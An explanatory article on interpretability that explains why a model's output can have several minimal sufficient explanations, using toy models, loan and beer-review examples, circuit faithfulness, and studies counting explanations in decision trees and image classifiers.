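# Several sufficient explanations for one model output: why they arise and what to do with them

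## Why can one output have more than one sufficient explanation?

A machine-learning model calculates an output from an input, and the details of that calculation are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. A bank's model takes an applicant's details and returns "approve"; a language model takes some text and returns a likely next word. Interpretability researchers study why trained models produce the outputs they do, often by looking for the parts of the input or the model that account for a given output. They often find more than one explanation. Two different sets of input features can each be enough to determine the output, or two different parts of a network can each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and each explanation passes the usual tests on its own.

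One output can have several sufficient explanations without anyone having made a mistake. Some models contain two routes to the same answer. In other cases, the test is too weak to rule out a wrong candidate, or the two explanations belong to different models. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions.

### Input subsets, attribution maps and circuits

Take a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $n$ features. For a set $S$ of features, write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the hybrid input that has the values of $x$ on $S$ and the values of some other input $z$ everywhere else. Then $S$ is a *sufficient subset* for $x$ when

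$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

A subset $S$ of the features is sufficient if the output stays the same whenever those features keep their values, however the others change. A sufficient subset is *minimal* when none of its proper subsets is sufficient. Researchers who work with logical guarantees call a minimal sufficient subset an *abductive explanation* (for example, Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*). A minimal subset isn't always the smallest one, since the same output can have one minimal subset with two features and another with only one.

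A part is *necessary* if removing it changes the output. Removing an input feature means letting its value vary, so feature $i$ is necessary for $x$ if some change to $x_i$ alone changes the output. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the necessary features are exactly those found in every minimal sufficient subset. If changing $x_i$ alone can change the output, then the other features together are not sufficient, and neither is any smaller set without $i$. If changing $x_i$ alone never changes the output, then the other features together are sufficient, and trimming them gives a minimal sufficient subset without $i$.

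"For every $z$" is a severe demand, and many practical tests soften it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) replaces it with an average over a reference distribution $\mathcal V$, the source of the replacement values, and lets the result miss by a tolerance $\epsilon$. With ordinary distance between numbers, the condition becomes

$$\left| f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal V}\, f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

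An *attribution map* gives each input feature an importance score for one output. Testing whether a map is sufficient requires a cut-off for which features to keep. A common test is to keep the $k$ highest-scoring features, mask the rest, and check whether the output stays the same.

A *circuit* lies inside the model. Draw the network as a graph, with its components (neurons, say, or whole layers) as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour when researchers *ablate* the rest, which means overwriting each outside component's activation with zero, with an average, or with the value it takes on another input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one version of the test as

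$$\left\| f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x) \right\| \le \delta,$$

where $f_G$ is the whole network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\alpha$ holds the values written over everything outside it, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The closeness of the match is the circuit's *faithfulness*. A survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, turns sufficiency and necessity into scores. Let $M$ measure performance on the behaviour, averaged over a set of inputs:

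$$\text{sufficiency}(C) = \frac{M(\text{everything outside } C \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{whole model})}, \qquad \text{necessity}(C) = 1 - \frac{M(C \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{whole model})}.$$

Minimality is harder to check for circuits than for input subsets. Under the strict definition, a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added, so it is minimal if no single feature can be removed. A circuit can stop being sufficient when components are added, so it may not be minimal even if no single component can be removed. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six components whose outputs are $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $0$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The network combines all six outputs with exclusive-or, so it computes $x_2$. Components 1, 2 and 3 by themselves also compute $x_2$,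 and removing any one of them breaks this circuit. But removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which computes $x_2$ alone.

Checking the other combinations gives five minimal circuits. One is component 1 alone, and each of the other four pairs component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. No component belongs to all five circuits, yet deleting any one of components 1 to 5 from the full network changes the output, so each of them is necessary. An input feature is necessary exactly when it is in every minimal explanation, but this equivalence can fail for circuit components because the effects of two deletions can cancel.

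### An OR rule and a loan

The smallest case of one output having several sufficient explanations has two features, each 0 or 1, and a model that returns 1 when at least one of them is 1. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses this as its opening example.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | {1, 2} |
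| (0, 1) | 1 | {2} |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {1} |
| (1, 1) | 1 | {1} and {2} |

At (1, 1), fixing either feature at 1 is enough to keep the output at 1. Changing only one of them doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary. The model's other three inputs have one explanation each, so the number of explanations depends on the input as well as the model.

A search procedure can easily hide the fact that an output has several sufficient explanations. The standard greedy method starts with all the features and drops each in turn if the rest are still sufficient. At (1, 1), it returns {2} if it tries to drop feature 1 first, and {1} if it tries feature 2 first. Both answers are correct, but neither run shows that the other exists. Attribution maps have the same problem. If a feature's score is how much the output falls when that feature alone is set to 0, both features score 0. Both score 1 if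 the score is instead how much the output rises when that feature alone is restored to an all-zero input.

Biradar and colleagues give a case with more at stake. A rule approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has a bank balance above 50,000. The applicant is 30, wants to study, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. There are three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Suppose the bank shows the applicant only the first. It is true, and these two features were enough. But there is a good deal that the applicant cannot infer from it:

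- whether credit score or bank balance played any part, let alone whether either would have been enough alone;
- whether age mattered more than credit score (Biradar and colleagues think credit score arguably has the better claim, since it suffices by itself and age does not);
- whether the loan would survive a change of purpose, which it would;
- what it would take to lose the loan, which is a lower credit score, a lower balance, and a change to either age or purpose, all together;
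- how many other explanations there are.

Now take a second applicant with the same age and purpose, a credit score of 600 and 10,000 in the bank. This person has exactly one abductive explanation, {age, purpose}, and both features in it are necessary. The two applicants would get the same notice from the bank, word for word. One of them could drop the course and keep the loan, and the other could not. A single sufficient explanation does not distinguish them. (Biradar and colleagues go on to combine the three sets into one score per feature.)

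### When there is only one minimal explanation

Plurality is not inevitable. Ask for a set of features that is sufficient for *all* inputs at once, and under one condition the minimal answer is unique. A set $S$ is sufficient for all inputs when any two inputs that agree on $S$ get the same output:

$$x_S = y_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The condition is that every combination of feature values is possible. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives the following proof, which splices two inputs.

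Let $S$ and $T$ both be sufficient for all inputs, and let $x$ and $y$ be inputs that agree on the features $S$ and $T$ share. Because of this agreement, we can construct a third input $z$ that matches $x$ on $S$ and $y$ on $T$, with any values elsewhere. Then $f(z) = f(x)$ because $S$ is sufficient, and $f(z) = f(y)$ because $T$ is sufficient. So $f(x) = f(y)$, and the shared features $S \cap T$ are themselves sufficient for all inputs.

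Repeating this over every sufficient set leaves one set that is contained in all the others. It is the only minimal set and also the smallest. Simas shows that it contains exactly those features that can each change the output on their own at some input. Bassan and colleagues also show that the minimal set is unique for models with yes-or-no features, and add that the greedy search then returns the same set whatever order it follows.

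The proof fails when $S$ and $T$ are sufficient only for a single input. In the OR example, let $a = (1,1)$, $S = \{1\}$ and $T = \{2\}$. The two sets share no features, so every input agrees with $a$ on the overlap, including $y = (0,0)$. The splice takes its first value from $a$ and its second from $y$, which gives $z = (1,0)$. The first step of the proof holds because $z$ keeps $x_1 = 1$, so the output is still 1. The second step infers $f(z) = f(y)$ from the fact that $z$ and $y$ agree on feature 2. But $T$ is sufficient only for $a$, where feature 2 is 1, and feature 2 is 0 in both $z$ and $y$. The inference is therefore invalid, and in fact $f(z) = 1$ while $f(y) = 0$.

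One output can have a very large number of sufficient explanations. Bassan and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when at least half of its features are 1. When all of them are 1, any half of the features is a minimal sufficient subset, so with 20 features the output has 184,756 such explanations.

The proof also fails when features are correlated, even for sets that must work on all inputs. Suppose only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur, and they get different outputs. Either feature alone then determines the output everywhere, so {1} and {2} are both minimal. Their overlap, the empty set, is not sufficient. The proof fails here because it needs the splice of the two inputs, (0, 1), which cannot occur.

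Correlation can even make a feature that the model ignores a sufficient explanation. Cooper and Amgoud consider a model that returns 1 exactly when $x_1$ is 0 and ignores $x_2$, and they suppose that the input (1, 0) is impossible. At (0, 0), {1} is a sufficient subset, but so is {2}, because whenever $x_2$ is 0, $x_1$ must be 0 as well. Cooper and Amgoud call this second explanation logically correct but superfluous. It disappears if the test covers all four combinations, but the model is then judged on an input that cannot arise. That seems a minor drawback with two features, but most combinations of pixel values or words are nonsense, and a model's behaviour on nonsense may be a poor guide to how it handles real inputs.

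A unique explanation is therefore available, but mostly where it is least useful. For the loan rule, the only minimal set that is sufficient for all applicants is {age, purpose, credit score, bank balance}, which contains every feature. The theorem does not guarantee a unique explanation of why one particular applicant got the loan.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation have also studied this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic counterfactual test, which explains causal claims through conditionals of the form "if the cause had not occurred, the effect would not have occurred." Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. This case, like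 the OR rule at (1, 1), is an example of *overdetermination*. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term in standard usage refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the example to neural networks. Ablating one component at a time to see whether the output changes is a counterfactual test, so it can miss causes in the same way. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation, removing either one barely changes that activation, and a search over single components will discard both. A related case is *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock lands first and Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had missed. Here a search finds the second cause only after removing the first. Mueller cautions against taking the analogy too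 far. As of 2024, researchers had documented preemption in language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, and the contributions of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Other theories of causation handle the bottle better by using sufficiency. Mackie (1965) discusses a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, and the fire could have started in other ways, but the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Age plays the same role in the loan example. It is not sufficient alone, but it is an indispensable part of {age, purpose}, which is sufficient but not necessary for the outcome. Andreas and Günther (2022) start from a causal model with no information about which events occur, add one of the overdetermining events, and check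 whether the model's equations then force the effect. They do, so the event counts as a cause, and the test never requires removing it. For input subsets, this corresponds to testing a part by keeping it rather than by removing it. When an output is overdetermined, the two tests give opposite results for the same part, and both are correct because the first measures sufficiency and the second necessity.

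### Redundancy, loose tests and rival models

An OR rule has two explanations when both inputs are 1, because either input alone is enough to make the output 1. Multiple explanations can also arise in other ways, and evidence for this cause is easy to confuse with evidence for something else. Suppose the training data contain only two inputs, (0, 0) with the label 0 and (1, 1) with the label 1. At least three models fit these data perfectly.

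| Model | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Minimal subsets for (1, 1) if every combination is possible | Minimal subsets for (1, 1) if only the training inputs are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | {1} and {2} | {1} and {2} |
| $x_1$ alone | 0 | 1 | {1} | {1} and {2} |
| $x_2$ alone | 1 | 0 | {2} | {1} and {2} |

The OR model has *redundancy*: more than one part of it can support the same output. Its two explanations both pass the strictest test, and both describe something the model does. The typical sign of redundancy is that removing either part alone changes little, while removing both changes the output. Barez and colleagues give redundant pathways as one reason why circuits in real networks are seldom both strictly necessary and strictly sufficient. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so other components may matter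 too.

The model that uses $x_1$ alone has one route. Its second explanation, in the last column, comes entirely from a *loose or method-dependent criterion*, here a test that looks only at inputs from the training data. The size of the tolerance can also create extra explanations. Suppose a model averages ten features, all equal to 1, and masking sets a feature to 0. With no tolerance, the only sufficient subset is all ten features. With a tolerance of 0.1, any nine are sufficient, so there are ten minimal subsets. With a tolerance of 0.2, any eight are sufficient, so there are 45. The model is the same in each case and has no spare route, since every feature contributes equally. The choice of test inputs matters in trained models too. Simas examined a fixed classifier of handwritten digits that takes sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve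 every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but it took fifteen to do so over all possible combinations.

Under the strict test, the last two rows of the table are an example of *many equally good models*. Each model has a single explanation for its output at (1, 1). The explanations differ because the calculations differ, and the training data give no reason to prefer one model to the other. Such a collection is usually called the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models of a given class whose loss (error on the data, by some chosen measure) is within a set tolerance of the best model's. If a researcher trains a network twice from different random starting points and finds that the two copies depend on different features, the researcher has learned something about the data and the training method, but this isn't evidence that either copy contains a backup.

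Testing the three toy models on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) is enough to tell them apart. With a real model, the inputs that would distinguish between explanations may never occur. A researcher who has only ordinary data is then in the same position as someone who sees only the last column of the table, where all three rows are the same.

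## How many sufficient input subsets does a prediction have, and does the model use them?

After finding one sufficient subset, a researcher can hide its features from the model. If the model still gives the same output, the remaining features contain another sufficient subset, and the researcher can search for it among them. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a procedure called *sufficient input subsets* (SIS) in *What made you do this?*, and others have since run variants on image classifiers.

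### Hide what you found and search again

SIS needs a number $f(x)$ to track, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen class, and a threshold $\tau$ that $f(x)$ must reach for the decision to count as unchanged. It also needs a way to hide a feature, which Carter and colleagues do by replacing the feature with its average value in the data. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with all the features and hide the one whose loss lowers $f$ the least. Do the same with those that remain, and continue until every feature is hidden. This is *backward selection*.
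2. Restore the features in reverse order, the last one hidden coming back first, and stop as soon as $f$ reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other features.
4. Stop when the features that are left cannot reach $\tau$ even together.

Step 1 hides every feature instead of stopping at the first drop below $\tau$ because a network's confidence can dip below the threshold and recover as more features are hidden. Stopping early can therefore leave a subset that is larger than necessary.

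A small example shows what the search finds and what it misses. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple hand-written model that scores a beer's taste from a review. Each sentiment word counts towards the nearest aspect word ("taste", "smell" or "appearance"). "Good" and "refreshing" are worth 0.6 each, and if both apply to the taste, the model takes the stronger score instead of adding them. The review "Tastes good, refreshing." therefore scores 0.6. Let $\tau$ also be 0.6.

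Hiding "Tastes" lowers the score to 0, while hiding either "good" or "refreshing" leaves it at 0.6. Suppose the search breaks the tie by hiding "good" first. It then hides the other two words and restores them, which brings the score back to 0.6 and makes {"Tastes", "refreshing"} the first subset. The only word left is "good", which scores 0 without an aspect word, so the search ends. {"Tastes", "good"} is equally sufficient, but SIS cannot return it because "Tastes" already belongs to the first subset.

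The subsets that SIS returns never share a feature. Carter and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the search tractable and the list short enough to read. It does no harm when the model's sufficient subsets don't overlap, as with the three explanations in the loan example. When they do overlap, SIS can miss almost all of them. For example, the earlier model returns 1 when at least half of its 20 features are 1. If we hide features by setting them to 0, SIS finds one set of ten, then the other ten, and stops with two of the 184,756 minimal subsets.

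Its subsets are also minimal only in a limited sense. Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be dropped from a subset, but it might still be possible to drop two features with opposite effects together, as happened with circuit components in the previous section.

### Listing every subset

To find the overlapping subsets, a program can search for the opposite kind of explanation at the same time. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the output when they alone are changed. If each word in the beer review is either present or hidden, hiding "Tastes" changes the score, and so does hiding "good" and "refreshing" together. The contrastive explanations are therefore {"Tastes"} and {"good", "refreshing"}.

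A set $S$ is sufficient when no change outside $S$ can alter the output, so $S$ must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Mathematicians call such a set a *hitting set*. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) points out that a program can therefore derive either list from the other.

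The program can also build both lists together. It proposes the smallest set that shares at least one element with every contrastive explanation found so far, then tests whether that set is sufficient. If not, some change outside the set alters the output, and the program trims that change down to a new contrastive explanation. If the set is sufficient, the program records it and stops proposing sets that contain it. This takes four steps on the beer review.

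| Proposed set | Sufficient? | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | contrastive: {"Tastes"} |
| {"Tastes"} | no | contrastive: {"good", "refreshing"} |
| {"Tastes", "good"} | yes | abductive: {"Tastes", "good"} |
| {"Tastes", "refreshing"} | yes | abductive: {"Tastes", "refreshing"} |

Any further proposal would have to include "Tastes" and one of the other two words, so it would contain a set already on the list. The search is therefore complete and, unlike SIS, has found both explanations.

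A complete list can be far too long to use, even for a model as simple as a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree asks about a different feature at every node, and for a given input both branches below each question lead to the same answer. A sufficient subset can include the feature in the first question, plus enough features to settle the branch that the input follows. Or it can leave out the first feature and include enough features to settle both branches. If each branch has $s$ minimal subsets, the tree has $s + s^2$ minimal subsets. A tree with one question has one, and adding levels one at a time raises the count to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806.

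Audemard and colleagues state a general lower bound. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are trees of depth only $\log_2(n+1)$ in which an input has at least

$$\left\lfloor \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{\frac{n+1}{2}} \right\rfloor$$

abductive explanations. With 63 features, a tree that never asks more than six questions can have an input with at least 431,439 of them. Asking only for the smallest subsets doesn't solve the problem, because Audemard and colleagues also prove that there can be exponentially many of those.

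A prediction from $n$ features can have at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal sufficient subsets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024) show this in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* using Sperner's theorem, a classical result in combinatorics that limits how many subsets a collection can have if none contains another. The "at least half" model reaches this limit.

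Trees learned from real data also have very large numbers of explanations. Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees on each of 90 standard datasets and counted the explanations for up to 100 test inputs per tree. Three of the datasets show the range.

| Dataset | Median number of abductive explanations | Largest number | Median number of contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 16 | 444 | 13 |
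| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 50 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 (handwritten digits) | 7,392,384 | 715,892,613,696,000 | 61 |

They also show one digit with 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations, some of which differ from each other in many pixels. The lists of contrastive explanations are short by comparison, which is possible because of the hitting-set relation. Thirty contrastive explanations of two features each, with no feature in common, give $2^{30}$ abductive explanations, about a billion, because each abductive explanation consists of one feature from every pair.

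Many of the explanations recombine a few dozen local choices, so a huge count doesn't have to mean that the tree contains a huge number of separate mechanisms. In the digit trees, a median of 9 features appeared in every explanation, and a median of 91 appeared in at least one.

### Counts on image classifiers

Listing every sufficient subset exactly depends on a quick test of whether a subset is sufficient, which decision trees allow. For a large neural network, the strict test requires proving that no change to the pixels outside the subset would change the label, which is usually infeasible. Researchers who count explanations for image classifiers therefore hide parts of the image and check the network's output. They also look only for subsets that are far apart, so their counts are weak evidence of the total number.

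Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a grid of 49 patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the confidence that VGGNet, a convolutional network, had in its label for the full image. Their main method is a *beam search*, which works on several candidates at once. It starts from the patches that an attribution map ranks highest, extends each candidate by one patch at a time, and keeps the extensions with the highest confidence until they pass the threshold. (The authors arrange the results in a diagram called a structured attention graph, or SAG, which shows how confidence falls as patches go missing.)

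About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches (a fifth of the image) or fewer. When the search kept 15 candidates at a time and allowed no shared patches, it found one explanation for 79% of the images, two for 15%, and three or four for 3%. When two explanations could share one patch, the proportion with only one fell to 59%, and at least 31% had several. A search that kept only three candidates found fewer explanations, so some of the images with a single explanation probably have others that the search missed.

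Shitole and colleagues also report averages of 1.87 explanations per image without sharing and 4.51 with one shared patch, which don't fit the percentages. For example, they give two as the most common number without sharing, although according to the percentages 79% of the images have only one. The percentages support the more modest conclusion that, on this network and by this test, a substantial minority of photographs have several well-separated explanations.

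Chockler and colleagues found far more with a tool called MultiReX. It ranks pixels by their estimated causal responsibility for the label, then places a circular window at a random point and widens it a few times. If the network still doesn't give the original label from the pixels inside the window, the tool moves the window towards higher-ranked pixels and tries again. Once the label appears, the tool trims the region, and at the end it keeps a set of regions that don't overlap. With the network VGG19, MultiReX found more than one explanation for 96% of the 3,923 images in ImageNet-mini. It found one for 151 images, two for 2,707, three for 826 and more than three for 239.

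A modified version of the structured attention graph search, run on the same images for comparison, found several explanations for 11% of them. Much of the gap between 96% and 11% arises because this older search returned nothing for about 80% of the images. It found more than one explanation for 434 (53%) of the 814 images where it returned something.

The two tools also accept different things as sufficient.

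| Search | Condition for a region to count | Images with several explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues, original | at least 90% of the original confidence | 18% (no shared patches) |
| Chockler and colleagues, modified version of that search | same top label and at least 40% of the original confidence | 11% |
| Chockler and colleagues, MultiReX | same top label, at any confidence | 96% |

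Neither condition is simply stricter than the other. Chockler and colleagues show a patch of a peacock photograph that passes a 40% confidence test even though the network's first choice for that patch is "monitor" and "peacock" comes twelfth. MultiReX, however, accepts a region that the network labels "peacock" with very little confidence, as long as no other label scores higher. The 96% therefore shows that VGG19 can usually pick the same label from two separate regions, but not that it is nearly as sure of the label as it was with the whole image.

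Separate regions can also carry the same information. Chockler and colleagues cut a picture of a dog into thin horizontal strips and keep either the odd strips or the even ones. A person sees the same dog in both halves. This is why MultiReX looks for regions in different places, and why any count that only requires different pixels calls for care.

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) uses a third search to relate the number of explanations to accuracy. It defines *minimal sufficient views* much as SIS defines its subsets: they share no pixels, each is enough to keep the predicted label, and hiding all of them changes the label. To save time, the search removes whole segments of the image and cuts what is left into finer segments as it goes. For one photograph of a cat, the network ResNet-101 had six views, including each ear,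 each eye with the facial stripes, and the stripes on the body.

When the search found only one view of an image, ResNet-101 was right 53.8% of the time. With two views it was right 80.8% of the time, and with ten or more, 93.7%. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, those with more views per image on average were also more accurate. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for the average number of views and 0.5 for average confidence. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for views was weaker, at 0.58.

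Kawano and colleagues suggest that networks perform well partly because several views support each prediction, which would be evidence of redundancy. But the correlation between accuracy and the number of views could also arise because some networks cope better with missing pixels. Such a network keeps its label on smaller fragments, and more of these fit into one image. It may well be more accurate too, without combining separate views when it sees the whole image. The counts also depend on the segment size used in the search. Coarser segments give fewer, larger views, though the ranking of the networks hardly changes. All of these networks are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, so the numbers may not apply to them.

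### Pixels that mean nothing to people

VGG19 labels one of the photographs that Chockler and colleagues examined "tennis racket". MultiReX finds two explanations for this label. One is part of the racket and the other is the player's shorts, which the network also labels "tennis racket" when the rest of the image is hidden. This doesn't show whether the network uses the shorts when the racket is visible. Hiding only the shorts won't settle that, because the racket is enough by itself to produce the label.

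Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found much stranger subsets. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they used backward selection to choose the 5% of pixels that best preserved the prediction, and set the rest to zero. The networks' confidence was slightly higher on these subsets than on the full images.

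Four people sorted 100 of the fragments into the ten classes and were right 19.2% of the time on average. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on the full images. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that a person would not recognise as relevant. They found the same on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an image on average to be 90% confident. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they ran along the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

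To test whether such fragments contain real information about the class or only reflect a quirk of the original network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. These are the results for one architecture, ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 95.2% |
| full | selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| full | random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
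| selected 5% of pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

A network trained only on the selected fragments does as well as one trained on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, which any network trained for accuracy may learn to use.

That conclusion is plausible, but the result could have another explanation. The kept pixels were selected using the original network, to support the class it had already predicted. If their positions tend to differ between ships and frogs, the pattern of kept and blank pixels reveals the original network's prediction. A new network could learn to read that pattern and would then reach about the accuracy of the original, which matches the observed result. The random fragments don't rule this out, since random positions carry no information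 about the class. A better control would be to train a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel set to the same colour.

Another of their results suggests that the subsets are specific to the network that produced them and mostly insufficient for others. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, classified the same subsets with 25.8% accuracy. The other two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, reached 29.2% and 27.5%.

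The search method also affects which pixels are selected. In the ResNet20 fragments, pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way backward selection breaks ties. A faster search that uses gradients gave a different distribution, concentrated around the edges. Both sets of pixels passed the sufficiency test, so the location of pixels in a sufficient subset is weak evidence of which parts of the image the network uses.

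There is some evidence that subset size matters in practice. Correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and lower confidence would normally make subsets larger. Averaging several networks into an ensemble raised both accuracy and subset size. Carter and colleagues suggest that the networks in an ensemble rely on different signals, so a subset has to work for several of them at once.

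### Subsets that the masking creates

Nobody knows which subsets a trained network uses, so it is hard to tell when a search for them has gone wrong. Camburu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing explanations on models whose rules they wrote themselves. Their taste model has two genuine explanations for "Tastes good, refreshing.", because either "good" or "refreshing" alone would produce the score. Another review the same model could be given is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing."

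Again there are two minimal sufficient subsets: "Tastes" with the first "amazing", and "Tastes" with the second. But the second "amazing" describes the smell, and the model doesn't use it to score the taste of the full review. When the test hides the word "smell", "Tastes" becomes the nearest aspect word, so the model attaches the second "amazing" to the taste. This second subset therefore passes the test, but it describes a calculation that the model performs only on the masked review. Camburu and colleagues call such a subset an artefact of removing features.

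A masking test can also miss features that the model uses. Another of their models adds up the scores for all three aspects, with a maximum of 1. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the appearance contributes 1, the smell 0.6 and the taste −0.6, for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}. The model also used "good", "smell", "bad" and "taste", but their effects cancel, so the minimal subset leaves them out. If we restore only "bad" and "taste", the score falls to 0.4. A subset that passes a masking test can therefore fail when words are added to it, which cannot happen under the strict definition in the previous section.

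Both problems come from testing the model on a single replacement for the missing features. The three common ways to replace them give different definitions of sufficiency. Let $b$ be a fixed masking value, $\mathcal V$ a distribution of replacement values, and $R$ a set of allowed inputs.

| Kind of sufficiency | Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ | the result may depend on one unusual input |
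| Probabilistic | $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $z \sim \mathcal V$ | rare exceptions pass, and the result depends on $\mathcal V$ |
| Robust | $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every $z$ in $R$ | a small $R$ asks too little and a large one includes nonsense |

SIS and the three image searches all use baseline sufficiency. Carter and colleagues compared masking inputs with average values and with values drawn at random from the data, and found that the two changed the predictions by about the same amount. This suggests that the choice between those two masks matters little, but it doesn't rule out artefacts, since both masks can break the connection between "amazing" and "smell".

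In the "at least half" model, which subsets are sufficient depends heavily on the definition. With all 20 features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, any ten features are sufficient and no nine are. Robust sufficiency gives the same answer if every combination is allowed. For the probabilistic version, suppose each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the output must stay the same at least 95% of the time. Six features are then enough, because the other 14 will almost always include at least four more 1s, and the number of minimal subsets drops from 184,756 to 38,760. Under robust sufficiency with a small $R$, in which at most three features may change, at least 17 features are still 1, so the empty set is sufficient.

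In the beer review, the strictest definition rejects both the artefact and the genuine explanation. If we fix "Tastes" and the second "amazing" and let the other words vary, the first "amazing" could become "horrible", which would change the score. If we instead fix "Tastes" and the first "amazing", "smell" could become a neutral word and a word nearby could become "horrible", which would then count against the taste. To pass, a subset has to fix more words, including some that matter only because other words in their place could have described the taste. Such a subset guarantees the score whatever the remaining words are, but it is a poor description of why the model scored this review as it did.

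The probabilistic version can fall between these extremes. If $\mathcal V$ contains only plausible reviews, this version never tests the model on gibberish. But correlated features then cause the problem that Cooper and Amgoud identified. If good taste and good smell usually go together in the reviews, the words about smell might pass a 90% test for the taste score even though the model ignores them.

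### Training a model to choose its own subset

All the searches so far run a finished model on inputs with large parts missing, which may never have appeared in its training data. Developers can avoid this by building the choice of features into the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a design in which a *selector* picks some of the input features and a *predictor* gives the answer from those features alone. The developers train both parts together on the correct answers, with a penalty for each feature selected, and don't need labels for which features are relevant.

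This makes partial inputs normal for the predictor, which never sees anything else, and it produces the explanation along with the prediction, with no separate search. So it seems the selected features must be the ones the model used, since the predictor had no access to the others.

Camburu shows that this doesn't follow, using another model with simple rules. If a review contains "very good", the selector picks only "very" and the predictor returns 1. If it contains "not good", the selector picks "not" and the predictor returns −0.8. If it contains "good" but neither of these phrases, the selector picks "good" and the predictor returns 0.8. Otherwise the selector picks nothing and the result is 0.

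For "The movie is very good.", the model outputs {"very"} as its explanation. But the whole model returns 0 when its input is only "very". The selector needs "good" in its input to pick "very", and its choice passes that information to the predictor. In effect, the selection works as a code between the two parts, which training allows because it rewards only correct answers and short selections. The subset is therefore sufficient for the predictor but not for the whole model. It may not be minimal either, since the penalty on length only encourages short selections.

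The developers can address this with a different training penalty. They run the whole model a second time with everything outside the selected subset replaced, and penalise it whenever the output changes. Selecting only "very" would then be penalised, because the model gives a different answer when "good" is replaced. The developers still have to choose what replaces the other features, with the same options as before: a fixed baseline, random samples, or the values most likely to change the output. This training makes subsets of the chosen kind more common, but it doesn't prove that any particular subset is sufficient, so each one still needs checking.

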